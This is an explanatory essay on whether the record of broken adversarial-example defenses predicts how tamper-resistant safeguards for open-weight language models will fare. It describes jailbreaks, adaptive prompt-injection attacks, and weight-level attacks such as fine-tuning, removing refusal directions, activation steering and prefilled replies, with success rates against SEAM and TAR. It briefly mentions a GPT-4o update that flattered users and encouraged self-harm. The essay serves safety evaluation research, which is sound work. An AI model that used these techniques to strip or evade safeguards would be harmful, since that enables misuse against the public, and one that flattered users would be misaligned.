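# Is the record of broken adversarial-example defenses a fair guide to tamper resistance in open-weight models?

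## What is being compared, and what would make the comparison fair?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Researchers have published defenses against such inputs for more than a decade, and attackers who studied those defenses have broken most of them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts one study that circumvented seven of nine defenses from a 2018 conference and a later one that broke all thirteen it examined.

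Newer research on tamper resistance deals with a different attacker. Some developers of large language models publish the models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds, and anyone who downloads the weights can change them. Researchers design tamper-resistant safeguards to survive such changes. These safeguards have only a short history of independent testing, so someone judging a new one may well turn to the record of adversarial-example defenses. Whether that is reasonable depends on how similar the two problems are and on exactly what conclusions the person draws from the record.

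### Attacks on inputs

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known illustration. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then shifted every pixel slightly up or down, in whichever direction raised the classifier's error. The picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The shift was 0.007 on the classifier's numerical scale, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

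Such a small change can matter because an image has so many pixels. Suppose part of the network adds up *n* input values, each multiplied by a weight of average size *m*. Shifting every value by ε in the unfavorable direction moves the sum by ε*mn*, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel changes by at most ε. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this roughly linear behavior was the main source of the weakness.

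The chatbot counterpart of an adversarial example is a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get an answer that the developer trained the model not to give. In both cases the attacker changes only the model's input.

### Attacks on weights

Open-weight models are models whose weights the public can download. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain why they are hard to safeguard. Users can easily switch off any filter that sits outside the model, and the developer cannot monitor use centrally. A release also cannot be undone. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

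That leaves whatever protection the developer can build into the weights. This is usually refusal training, which trains a model to decline harmful requests. Developers do this by fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on a further, much smaller set of examples. Each step of fine-tuning adjusts the weights slightly to fit one batch of those examples. A weight holder, meaning anyone with a full copy of the weights, can use the same technique to undo refusal training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, observed that refusal training gives substantial protection against jailbreaks but breaks down after a handful of fine-tuning steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, cite work that removed refusals by pruning instead, which deletes selected neurons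 or components of the weights.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the purpose of tamper-resistant safeguards as making their removal take an amount of work closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. TAR, a method from Tamirisa and colleagues, is one way to attempt this. During training, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning run, checks how well the safeguard survived, and adjusts the starting weights so that the next simulated attack does worse. A second term in the training objective is there to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to refusals and to knowledge restriction, where the safeguard should leave the model unable to answer questions about, for instance, biological weapons.

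### The two problems in symbols

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the input-space defender's task as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the formula, x is an input, y is its correct answer, and θ is the model's weights. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, whose size ‖δ‖ may not exceed the perturbation budget ε. Under the measure of size that Mądry and colleagues used, no pixel may change by more than ε. The loss L rises as the model's output gets more wrong, so the inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause on one input. The expected value E is the average of that maximum over inputs drawn from the data the model is supposed to handle. The developer chooses θ to make this average as small as possible.

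A low value here is a strong guarantee because it covers every permitted perturbation, including those nobody has thought of. But as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, evaluators usually cannot compute the inner maximum exactly and have to approximate it by attacking the model. A failed attack may mean that no damaging δ exists, or only that the evaluator did not find one.

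Tamper resistance has no formula of the same standing, but its threat models (statements of what the attacker wants, knows and may do) suggest one. The developer releases θ once. The weight holder then solves:

max over A with cost(A) ≤ C of harm(A(θ)), subject to capability(A(θ)) ≥ τ

A is any procedure that modifies the released model θ: fine-tuning, pruning, interference with the model's internal activations, or several in a row. A(θ) is the resulting model. The cost of A counts compute, data and attempts, and the attack budget C is the highest cost the attacker will accept. Harm is a score for how much dangerous help the modified model gives. Capability is a score for its general competence, and τ is the threshold below which the model is no longer worth having. The developer wants a θ for which this maximum is low.

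Researchers have specified these terms differently. For C, Tamirisa and colleagues gave 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit. They also assumed that the attacker would not use a significant fraction of the compute used in the original training, because someone with that much compute could train a model without safeguards. For knowledge restriction, they measured harm by the model's accuracy on the relevant part of WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, specificity and convincingness. They set τ to allow a loss of at most 10% of the model's original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

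Without such a threshold, an attacker could "win" with a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to help anyone. A defender could cheat in a similar way, as Tamirisa and colleagues mention, by overwriting the weights with noise, which makes the model very resistant to tampering but useless. A sensible test therefore has to require that both the released model and the tampered one be capable.

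In the input-space formula, the attacker leaves θ unchanged and starts afresh with each x, so a defense can hold on some inputs, fail on others, and still earn a middling score. An attacker who holds the weights can change θ itself. One successful run yields a model that answers every later request, and the attacker can share that model. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The limits also differ in kind, since ε restricts how far an input may move and C restricts the attacker's budget.

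Tamper resistance is in one sense a harder problem than defense against adversarial examples, because someone who holds the weights can also type prompts, and so has every option of an input-space attacker and more. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) calls defense against fine-tuning "strictly harder" than defense against adversarial examples or jailbreaks. It cites *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an essay arguing that the adversarial problems of the language-model era, including making models resist fine-tuning, are harder to define, solve and evaluate. But it doesn't follow that tamper-resistance safeguards will fail at least as often as the old defenses did, because published safeguards rarely take on the whole problem. Tamirisa and colleagues, for example, considered only fine-tuning attackers and set jailbreaks aside. Such a narrow claim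 may hold up better than a broad claim about an easier problem. And if safeguards are harder to evaluate, some bad ones will go unexposed for longer, which would make the observed failure rate too low.

### Base rates and the reference-class problem

Using the record of broken defenses to forecast tamper resistance means relying on a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in a set of past cases called the reference class. But any one case belongs to many reference classes, and their base rates differ.

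Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a version of a well-known puzzle. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only ten of them paid. Ten of the attendees are former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is both Canadian and a former Boy Scout. The probability that he sneaked in is 99% if he is judged as a member of the crowd, 10% if he is judged as a former scout, and 33% if he is judged as a Canadian. The class that fits him best, Canadian former scouts, contains nobody else, so it provides no frequency to use.

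In this puzzle, we can work out whether Alfred paid from the structure of the case, specifically how the groups overlap, without using any of the three frequencies. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which makes eleven, but only ten people paid, so at least one payer was both a scout and a Canadian. Alfred is the only person who was both, so he must have paid.

A new tamper-resistant safeguard likewise belongs to several classes. It is a published defense against a machine-learning attack, like the broken input-space defenses. It also restricts the use of something the attacker already has, like copy protection for software. The class of tamper-resistant safeguards fits better than either of these, but it is young and small. Roth and Tolbert describe this trade-off, in which requiring the members of a class to resemble the case in hand more closely leaves fewer of them to count.

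They also argue that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions, because wherever two forecasting models disagree over a sizeable group of cases, the outcomes will show that at least one of them is wrong. There are too few tested tampering defenses to do this yet. Hossain and colleagues put the number of proposed defenses in the dozens, and each one yields an outcome only if it has been independently attacked. For now, the choice of reference class has to rest on argument about which similarities matter.

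### Three things that could carry over

The record of broken defenses contains three separate things: the failure rate (the share of published defenses that later attackers broke), the causes of those failures, and the rules for testing a defense, which the field developed largely by learning from flawed tests.

Gradient masking is one reason defenses fail. Many attacks on inputs follow the gradient, the direction of change that raises the loss fastest. A defense may obscure the gradient, which makes standard attacks stall. Carlini and colleagues stress that this does not reduce the number of damaging inputs, and an attacker who finds the direction another way can still reach them. To learn whether anything similar happens in weight space, we would have to study how the defenses work, not just count how many have failed.

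Carlini and colleagues ask the defender to state a threat model, assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defense works, and test it with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for that particular defense. Off-the-shelf attacks are not enough, because their designers tuned them to earlier defenses. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) write in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that previous evaluation papers concentrated on the result, showing that a defense failed, while theirs explains the method of attacking one.

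The rules require the fewest assumptions to transfer. They rest on the fact that a defense must withstand every permitted attack, while a tester can try only some of them. Both formulas contain a maximum over permitted attacks, so the rules apply to tamper resistance even if everything else about the two fields differs. Researchers have begun to apply them there. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attackers, some of which they added after finding attacks that broke intermediate versions. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings of each attack on each model.

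The causes of failure in adversarial-example defenses carry over to tamper resistance only if the two share a mechanism. The causes can carry over even when the failure rate does not. If designers of tamper-resistant safeguards know about gradient masking and check for it, the same hazard will produce fewer published failures.

The rate is the most demanding of the three. The old percentage is a good estimate of the new one only if the hazards, the attackers' effort, and the standard of testing before publication are all roughly comparable, or their differences cancel out. Better testing before publication should lower the share of safeguards that break afterwards. It is hard to say how much lower, because the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had already passed evaluations that attempted adaptive attacks.

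### The forecast at issue

The old record might inform a narrow forecast of how likely a research group's newly published tamper-resistant safeguard is to hold up under adaptive attack.

Whether a safeguard "holds up" has to be judged against what the group claimed. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside a defense's stated threat model can be useful research but does not break that defense. By the same standard, a safeguard on model weights fails if an attacker who knows its design and stays within the stated C obtains a model that is both harmful and capable. Qi and colleagues urge researchers to limit their claims to constrained and well-defined threat models. The forecast should also depend on the size of the claim, since withstanding 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is harder than withstanding 500. If nobody has attacked a safeguard, the fact that it is unbroken is no evidence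 that it works.

Whether tamper resistance is possible in principle is a separate question from whether the next paper's safeguard will hold. With no limit on C, Casper and colleagues consider it known to be impossible, since enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. With a finite C, they consider it unclear whether developers can ever build in enough resistance to be a meaningful barrier to misuse. Most published attempts can fail even in a field where a good method exists, as happened with adversarial examples. Adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on perturbed inputs, has limits but remains robust in empirical tests, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. Conversely, a proof that some suitable θ exists would be little evidence that a given team had found it.

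## What does the record of broken input-space defenses contain?

The core of the record is four papers, published between 2017 and 2025, in which attackers re-tested other researchers' defenses. The attackers chose their targets in different ways and did not all mean the same thing by "broken". Both differences affect how much we can infer from the counts about a different kind of defense.

### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

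By 2017 several groups had turned from classifying adversarial examples correctly to detecting them, so that a system could reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors from the first seven papers to propose any. They rebuilt seven of the detectors because the designers had not released their code.

Carlini and Wagner tested the detectors against attackers who knew different amounts. Six of the ten did much worse than their designers had believed, even when the attacker did not know a detector was present. None withstood an attacker who knew its parameters. Carlini and Wagner measured robustness by how much, on average, the attacker had to change an image to fool both the classifier and the detector. By their count, five detectors gave no extra robustness, three gave slightly more, and two helped only on simple datasets.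 The detector that was hardest to fool switches off random parts of the network and checks whether the answer changes. Attackers had to alter small color photographs about five times as much as they did without it. A person still could not see the alterations, but Carlini and Wagner considered this the only detector that was "not completely broken".

A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, came close to a census of the defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They kept nine defenses whose designers claimed robustness under white-box access, where the attacker knows the model and the defense completely and can compute gradients. They left out two defenses that came with proofs and one whose designers claimed robustness only against less informed attackers.

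Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly, staying within each paper's threat model. The one they partly defeated was Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one produced by a generative model before classifying it. Their attack on it succeeded 45% of the time. The remaining two defenses, both forms of adversarial training, performed as their designers had claimed.

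Designers learned to try adaptive attacks on their defenses before publishing them. Tramèr and colleagues put the share of defenses tested this way at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether the better testing had produced better defenses, they attacked thirteen from three leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition. They reduced the performance of every one below what its designers had reported. Twelve of the thirteen design teams replied and agreed that the attacks worked.

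The paper's abstract describes all thirteen as having attempted adaptive evaluations, but in three of the case studies, Tramèr and colleagues note that the original paper contained no explicit adaptive analysis. The other ten teams did try to break their own defenses but missed attacks that outsiders then found.

### Language models, 2025 and 2026

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) did the same for twelve language-model defenses. Some target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injections, in which a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against its user.

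This work falls between the image-classifier and open-weight cases. The weights stay fixed, as with image classifiers. But the attacker is not limited to a small perturbation ε and can write any text, succeeding if the model does the forbidden thing.

Nasr and colleagues chose defenses that use a range of techniques: extra instructions in the prompt, training on known attacks, separate filter models, and checks meant to be hidden from the attacker. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but most of the rates rose above 90% under adaptive attack. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, 2% of a fixed set of known attacks succeeded, compared with 96% of adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded less often against a filter called PIGuard, at 71%. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers, who succeeded in every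 scenario. On a subset of these scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

Gradient masking, the main problem in 2018, had little to do with these failures. Gradient-based attacks are still unreliable on text, so a designer gains little by disrupting them. The designers had mostly tested against fixed lists of old attack prompts or run generic attacks with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the testing image researchers did a decade earlier. Poor testing can therefore produce a high failure rate in a new setting even when the old technical cause is absent. The same could happen with tamper resistance, whatever role gradients play there.

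Results from 2026 point in the same direction, though the numbers vary a lot. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) recounts a study by Zhan and colleagues in which attacks got past each of the eight injection defenses tested more than half the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a milder result. On one small model, the success rate of the best attack on each defense, averaged across defenses, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time against some defenses, including PIGuard and MetaSecAlign, far below the rates Nasr and colleagues had achieved. A success rate evidently depends on the attacker and model as much as on the defense.

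Robustness also depends on how long the attacker keeps trying. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget.

A filter that runs outside the model has done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, but a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reported that it was still unknown whether similar outside checks on an AI agent's actions would survive a strong, optimized attack. Even if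 they would, outside filters offer little protection for open-weight models, because users can switch them off.

### Three ways to fail

**Spoiled gradients.** A network normally receives a pixel's brightness as a single number, such as 0.66. Thermometer encoding, one of the ICLR 2018 defenses, replaces that number with a row of digits, here 1111110000, with a 1 for each tenth the brightness exceeds. The row stays the same if the brightness rises to 0.67, and the next digit jumps from 0 to 1 once the brightness passes 0.7. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so an attack cannot follow it.

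The designers built an attack for these inputs, and the model classified 50% of images correctly under it. Athalye and colleagues ran the model as normal but replaced the staircase with a smooth ramp when computing gradients, which reduced accuracy to 0%. The designers reported 80% accuracy when they combined the encoding with adversarial training. The same approach reduced that to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training without the encoding.

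In the designers' own original tests, adversarial images made for a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker who knows more about the model should not do worse, so the white-box attack must have missed damaging inputs.

Another team trained several networks together and rewarded them for disagreeing about the wrong answers, hoping that no single perturbation would fool them all. The design does not hide the gradient. The team reported 48% accuracy at a small perturbation budget, but its attacks were badly tuned and ran for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues then broke the defense with existing techniques. Accuracy fell to 26% when they tripled the step size, to 10% when they let the attack run until it stopped improving, and to 0% when they repeated it and added a different type of attack.

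A third defense pairs an image classifier with ten detectors, one for each class of object. If the classifier labels an image "dog", the system checks the dog detector's score and rejects the image if it is too low. An attacker therefore has to fool both the classifier and the detector that matches its label. The designers tested the defense with an adaptive attack, but one term of the attack's objective was wrong. After fooling the classifier, the attack raised the scores of wrong-class detectors in general, including ones the system would never check, which wasted part of the perturbation budget. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class at a time and targeted both the classifier and the matching detector, which lowered accuracy from 30% to 11%. They had expected the defense to hold, and its designers seemed to have done everything else right.

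Of these three failures, only the thermometer-encoding one depends on how gradients behave with respect to an input. The other two teams stopped too early or attacked the wrong thing, and people who test safeguards on model weights can make either mistake just as easily.

### Can the record be read as a failure rate?

It is tempting to add up the counts and call the result a failure rate. One obstacle is that "broken" covers very different outcomes. Carlini and Wagner measured how much further an attacker had to move an image. Athalye and colleagues measured accuracy within the perturbation budget that each paper had set. For Tramèr and colleagues, it was enough to show that a defense did substantially worse than its designers had reported. Their results range from total collapse to a partial loss:

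| Defense | How it works | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | Keeps only the strongest signals in each layer | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error Correcting Codes | Combines many networks, each trained to separate the classes differently | 57% | under 5% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Discards random pixels and reconstructs the image | 50% | 32% |
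| Mixup Inference | Averages the model's answers over blends of the input with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, generative version | Picks the class whose detector gives the highest score | 55% | 37% |

The figures in the last column can overstate how much a defense helped. The model behind Mixup Inference scored 42.5% without it, so the defense added almost nothing. ME-Net kept 32%, but adversarial training alone gives more than 40% on the same type of network, so adding ME-Net made the model worse. Still, anyone counting failures has to decide whether to group a defense whose claimed accuracy fell from 55% to 37% with one whose accuracy fell from 50% to zero. One of the six "complete" breaks of 2018 is also doubtful, because the method's designers told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defense, although they had argued that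 it was hard to evade.

The cases are also not all independent, so they are weaker evidence about the next defense than the same number of unrelated failures would be. Seven of the nine defenses from 2018 shared one weakness. The ten detectors from 2017 came from seven papers, and several used close variants of the same idea. Three of the thirteen defenses from 2020 combine multiple networks, and Tramèr and colleagues discovered only afterwards that some of the defenses they had selected could fail in similar ways. Three of the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested are small language models fine-tuned to tell harmless prompts from known attacks.

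Duplication can also hide successes. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, collected defenses to test whether AI agents could break them. They found dozens of variants of adversarial training that an attacker could treat as the same defense, and deliberately included only a few. Counting every such paper separately would probably lower a re-evaluation's failure rate.

Carlini and colleagues found 1,652 papers that seemed to concern defenses against adversarial examples. They put the number of peer-reviewed defenses that later work had shown to be ineffective at just over thirty. Even allowing for the many false matches in the larger figure, most published defenses have presumably never faced a serious outside attack in print. The researchers could get the code to run for only 46 of the 211 papers that had distinct defenses and public code.

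Attackers had many defenses to choose from and could have picked the weak ones, which would make the failure rate too high. Tramèr and colleagues give mixed reasons for their choices. They selected k-Winners Take All because it is designed to destroy gradients, which earlier work had called a fundamental flaw. They selected another defense because it strengthened an older one and they expected it to be a strong candidate. All thirteen had passed review at a leading conference. If reviewers can judge quality at all, the defenses that nobody re-tested are probably worse than these thirteen.

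Unpublished failed attacks are harder to account for. According to Carlini and colleagues, academics generally don't regard breaking a single defense as a research contribution, so attack papers tend to present a weakness shared by many defenses. If a successful attack on one defense is hard to publish, an unsuccessful one is even harder. This publication bias doesn't seem to have distorted the results within the main papers, since Athalye and colleagues reported the two defenses they could not break, and Tramèr and colleagues state that they included every defense they initially selected. But a team that attacked thirteen defenses and broke four might never have written a paper.

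*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) introduces a tool that assembles attacks from known components and evaluates it on 24 defenses. The tool found markedly stronger attacks than AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks, for ten of the defenses, and attacks that were about as strong or slightly stronger for the other fourteen. This does not show that those fourteen are sound, since AutoAttack may already have beaten some of them and a human expert might have beaten more. It shows that less dramatic results can be published when the contribution is the tool and does not depend on every defense failing.

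The best reply to these doubts is the way Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defenses. When two defenses rested on the same idea, or seemed likely to fail in the same situations, they took only one. They fixed the list before they knew the results, and all thirteen still fell short. The 2018 study also helps, because Athalye and colleagues took every defense at one conference that met their criteria, which left little room to favor easy targets. Given both studies, it is hard to argue that the high failure rate comes mainly from attackers choosing weak defenses. The studies do much less to resolve the other problems. The thirteen used varied ideas, but twelve were image-classifier defenses from the same few years, and the attackers' standard for success allowed partial breaks.

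The record also depends on who attacked the defenses. Nicholas Carlini is an author of all four main re-evaluations, and Florian Tramèr of two. By early 2019, Carlini and colleagues could cite seventeen papers that exposed faulty evaluations, several of them by groups that did not include him. But the headline counts mostly show how defenses fare against a few of the field's most experienced attackers. The best AI agent in *AutoAdvExBench* broke only 21% of the real-world defenses in early 2025. Expert attacks are the right test of whether a defense can withstand the best available attack, but a new field without such attackers would show fewer broken defenses for a while, even if its defenses were no better. That shortage may not last. Tramèr and colleagues insisted in 2020 that no one could automate adaptive attacks, but in *Claudini* (2026) AI agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed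 more than thirty existing methods for jailbreaks and prompt injection.

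## How much more can a weight holder try?

A weight holder can attack a model in more ways than most tests of tamper resistance have covered. One version of the argument from this fact is sound, but it does not prove that tampering safeguards must fail more often than input-space defenses did.

### The options

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) groups the ways around an open-weight model's safeguards by whether the attacker changes the inputs, the weights, or the model's internal states.

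The best-studied change to the weights is fine-tuning. An attacker can update every weight, or use LoRA, which takes less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Hossain and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data makes models more willing to help with harmful requests. Attackers can also prune the parts of the network that a safeguard depends on.

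A weight holder can make some edits without training. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In many chat models, refusal depends largely on one direction, a particular pattern in those numbers, and removing that direction from the weights stops most refusals. Young (2026) notes in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that automated tools for this are public and that many models edited this way are available for download.

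A weight holder can also steer the model without changing its weights, by adding or subtracting a pattern in its activations while it runs. They can also write the first words of the reply themselves. Refusals usually come at the start of a reply, so a model that has to continue from an agreeable opening is more likely to answer. Casper and colleagues add several rarer options, such as merging the model with another one, storing its weights at lower precision, and training a second model to imitate it. They note that research on tamper resistance has concentrated on fine-tuning.

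Attackers can combine these methods. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested a Llama model with 3 billion weights protected by SEAM, a safeguard meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. On BeaverTails, a collection of harmful requests, removing a refusal direction succeeded 41% of the time, fixing the start of the reply succeeded 20% of the time, and doing both succeeded 80% of the time. On a larger model protected by TAR, however, and with a different set of requests, adding the fixed opening lowered the success rate from 62% to 43%.

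### Why the number of weights settles little

Many of the image defenses in the record protected classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of color photographs measuring 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has three color values, so the attacker has 3,072 numbers to adjust. Someone who holds the weights of Llama-3.1-8B can adjust about 8 billion, roughly 2.6 million times as many.

This may favor the weight holder. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to tiny changes adding up over many pixels, and the same might happen over many weights. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) also supports a link between dimension and vulnerability. In its experiments, an attacker who controlled the activations of a single token (a word or piece of a word) could dictate up to about a hundred tokens of the text that followed. Across models whose sizes differed a hundredfold,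 the attacker needed 16 to 25 bits of control for each bit of output.

But we can't judge how hard it is to find a working attack from the number of possible attacks. That number is already enormous for text prompts. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Successful tampering also often uses very little of the space available. On Hossain and colleagues' harmfulness scale, full fine-tuning averaged 0.82 across 21 models and LoRA averaged 0.81, although LoRA trains far fewer parameters.

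Edits to the refusal direction are even smaller. The rank of a change to a weight matrix is the number of independent patterns it combines. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has nearly 17 million entries, but 8,192 numbers are enough to specify a rank-1 change to it. Young compared several methods of removing refusal directions, which make changes of rank 1 to 6, with a newer method that makes rank-50 changes. Young also cites an estimate that the weights critical to safety make up about 3% of a model's parameters.

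In Llama-3.1-8B a direction has 4,096 numbers, not many more than a CIFAR-10 image. The attacker can compute the direction from the model's activations instead of searching for it. Kuo and colleagues had only 96 settings left to try. In this case the weight holder had much less to search in practice than the image attacker, which made the attack easier.

Many of these options may also duplicate one another. Che and colleagues ran eleven attacks on 65 versions of one Llama model and found that three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in how well the attacks worked. Pruning and fine-tuning on harmless data behaved much like some of the prompting attacks. Fine-tuning on harmful data behaved differently from all the other attacks, so in that study it was the main advantage of having access to the weights.

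### The containment argument

Since a weight holder can also type prompts, the set *I* of input-space attacks is a subset of *W*, the set of everything a weight holder can do. It follows that

max over a in W of harm(a) ≥ max over a in I of harm(a)

This holds whenever the two attackers face the same model and have the same goal and budget. It still holds if the tampered model must stay capable, because an unmodified model meets that requirement, provided the developer released a useful one.

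Theoretical work suggests that *W* is also strictly larger in what it can make a model do. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved that for some sets of questions, no transformer (the standard design for language models) can be steered to every possible set of answers with prompts of reasonable length. They also proved that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known method can always do it quickly. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) describes transformers that can memorize any dataset of a certain form through weight tuning, but not through any number of tunable tokens added to the input.

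Conversely, changes to weights can imitate prompts. *Learning without training* (2025) showed that, in a single transformer block, a prompt has the same effect as a rank-1 change to the block's weights. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended this to whole models of the kinds now in use, with small changes at every layer. The changes have to be recomputed for each token, so they don't produce a single tampered model that someone could save and share.

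None of these proofs is about harmful requests in particular. If a jailbreak already gets an attacker everything they want from a model, the extra power of tampering does not help them.

Che and colleagues provide the best direct comparison. They used eight unlearning methods to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to lose knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They then tried to recover that knowledge with five input-space attacks and six kinds of tampering, and measured the result on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, where guessing scores 25%. The table shows the undefended model and the best version from each of four methods.

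| Unlearning method | WMDP-Bio score, no attack | After the best input-space attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation quality before attack, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

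The second row shows that testing with prompts alone can be very misleading, since prompting barely moved the score while tampering brought back nearly all the missing knowledge. The fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 steps and 128 examples. Across the 65 models, the better of two types of fine-tuning matched or beat the best input-space attack on 64. When the UK AI Security Institute contributed a private prompting attack, fine-tuning still did at least as well on 60. The design may have held the prompting attacks back, because each had to find a single addition to the prompt that worked for every question, whereas a real attacker can tailor a prompt to one question.

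The containment argument still holds in the top row, where prompting beat tampering on the undefended model. A weight holder could have used the same prompt, so the best possible attack with weight access scores at least 75%. The argument applies to the best possible attacks, and Che and colleagues' tampering attacks weren't the best possible, since an experiment can only compare attacks that somebody has found.

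It also can't show whether attacks succeed more often in one field than in the other. The image attackers wanted a wrong label from a small classifier, while a weight holder wants competent help from a language model. Neither set of attacks contains the other, so the 2018 and 2020 results don't set a minimum for how often tampering will succeed.

The argument does have force against a developer who claims that a weight holder cannot get harmful help by any means, because any jailbreak of the released model refutes that claim. The adaptive prompting that beat most of the twelve defenses Nasr and colleagues tested is directly relevant to a claim this broad, and weight access makes the old record a stronger warning. If the developer claims only resistance to fine-tuning, the weight holder's ability to use prompts as well does not strengthen the argument, because the developer did not promise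 to withstand prompts.

### Attacks that skip the training

Most published safeguards make the narrower claim, and Kuo and colleagues set out to show how much that claim does not cover. They argue that a pretrained model already has a great deal of harmful knowledge, so an attacker may only need to get past its refusals. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SEAM and with TAR, then attacked both versions by removing a refusal direction and by making the reply start with fixed text. Neither attack involves gradient-based training. A separate language model judged whether each answer was harmful.

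On BeaverTails, removing a direction raised the attack's success rate from 2% to 73% against SEAM and from 5% to 26% against TAR. The same attack reached 85% on the model without either safeguard. A fixed opening alone reached only 6% against SEAM and 9% against TAR.

These figures count a request as a success if any of the 96 settings produced a harmful answer. A weight holder can try all 96, but would then have to pick out the answer that worked. Kuo and colleagues therefore also tested a single setting, chosen in advance on other requests. With that setting, SEAM still failed 58% of the time, while TAR failed 6% of the time, hardly more than with no attack. So the evidence against SEAM is strong, but the evidence against TAR depends on the number of attempts allowed and on the measurement. In a second experiment, with a different judge and set-up, the same kind of attack succeeded against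 TAR 83% of the time. On another set of requests, HarmBench, the paper gives TAR's figure for the full search as 33% in one place and 77% in another.

In the second experiment, direction removal also did better than fine-tuning against every existing safeguard for which the paper reports both figures, for example 98% to 73.4% against SEAM. This seems to conflict with *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* (Casper, 2025), which generalized from earlier studies that fine-tuning brings out a hidden harmful ability at least as well as any other method. But the fine-tuning here was mild, with only a tenth of the training examples harmful, and it didn't get 96 attempts per request, as direction removal did.

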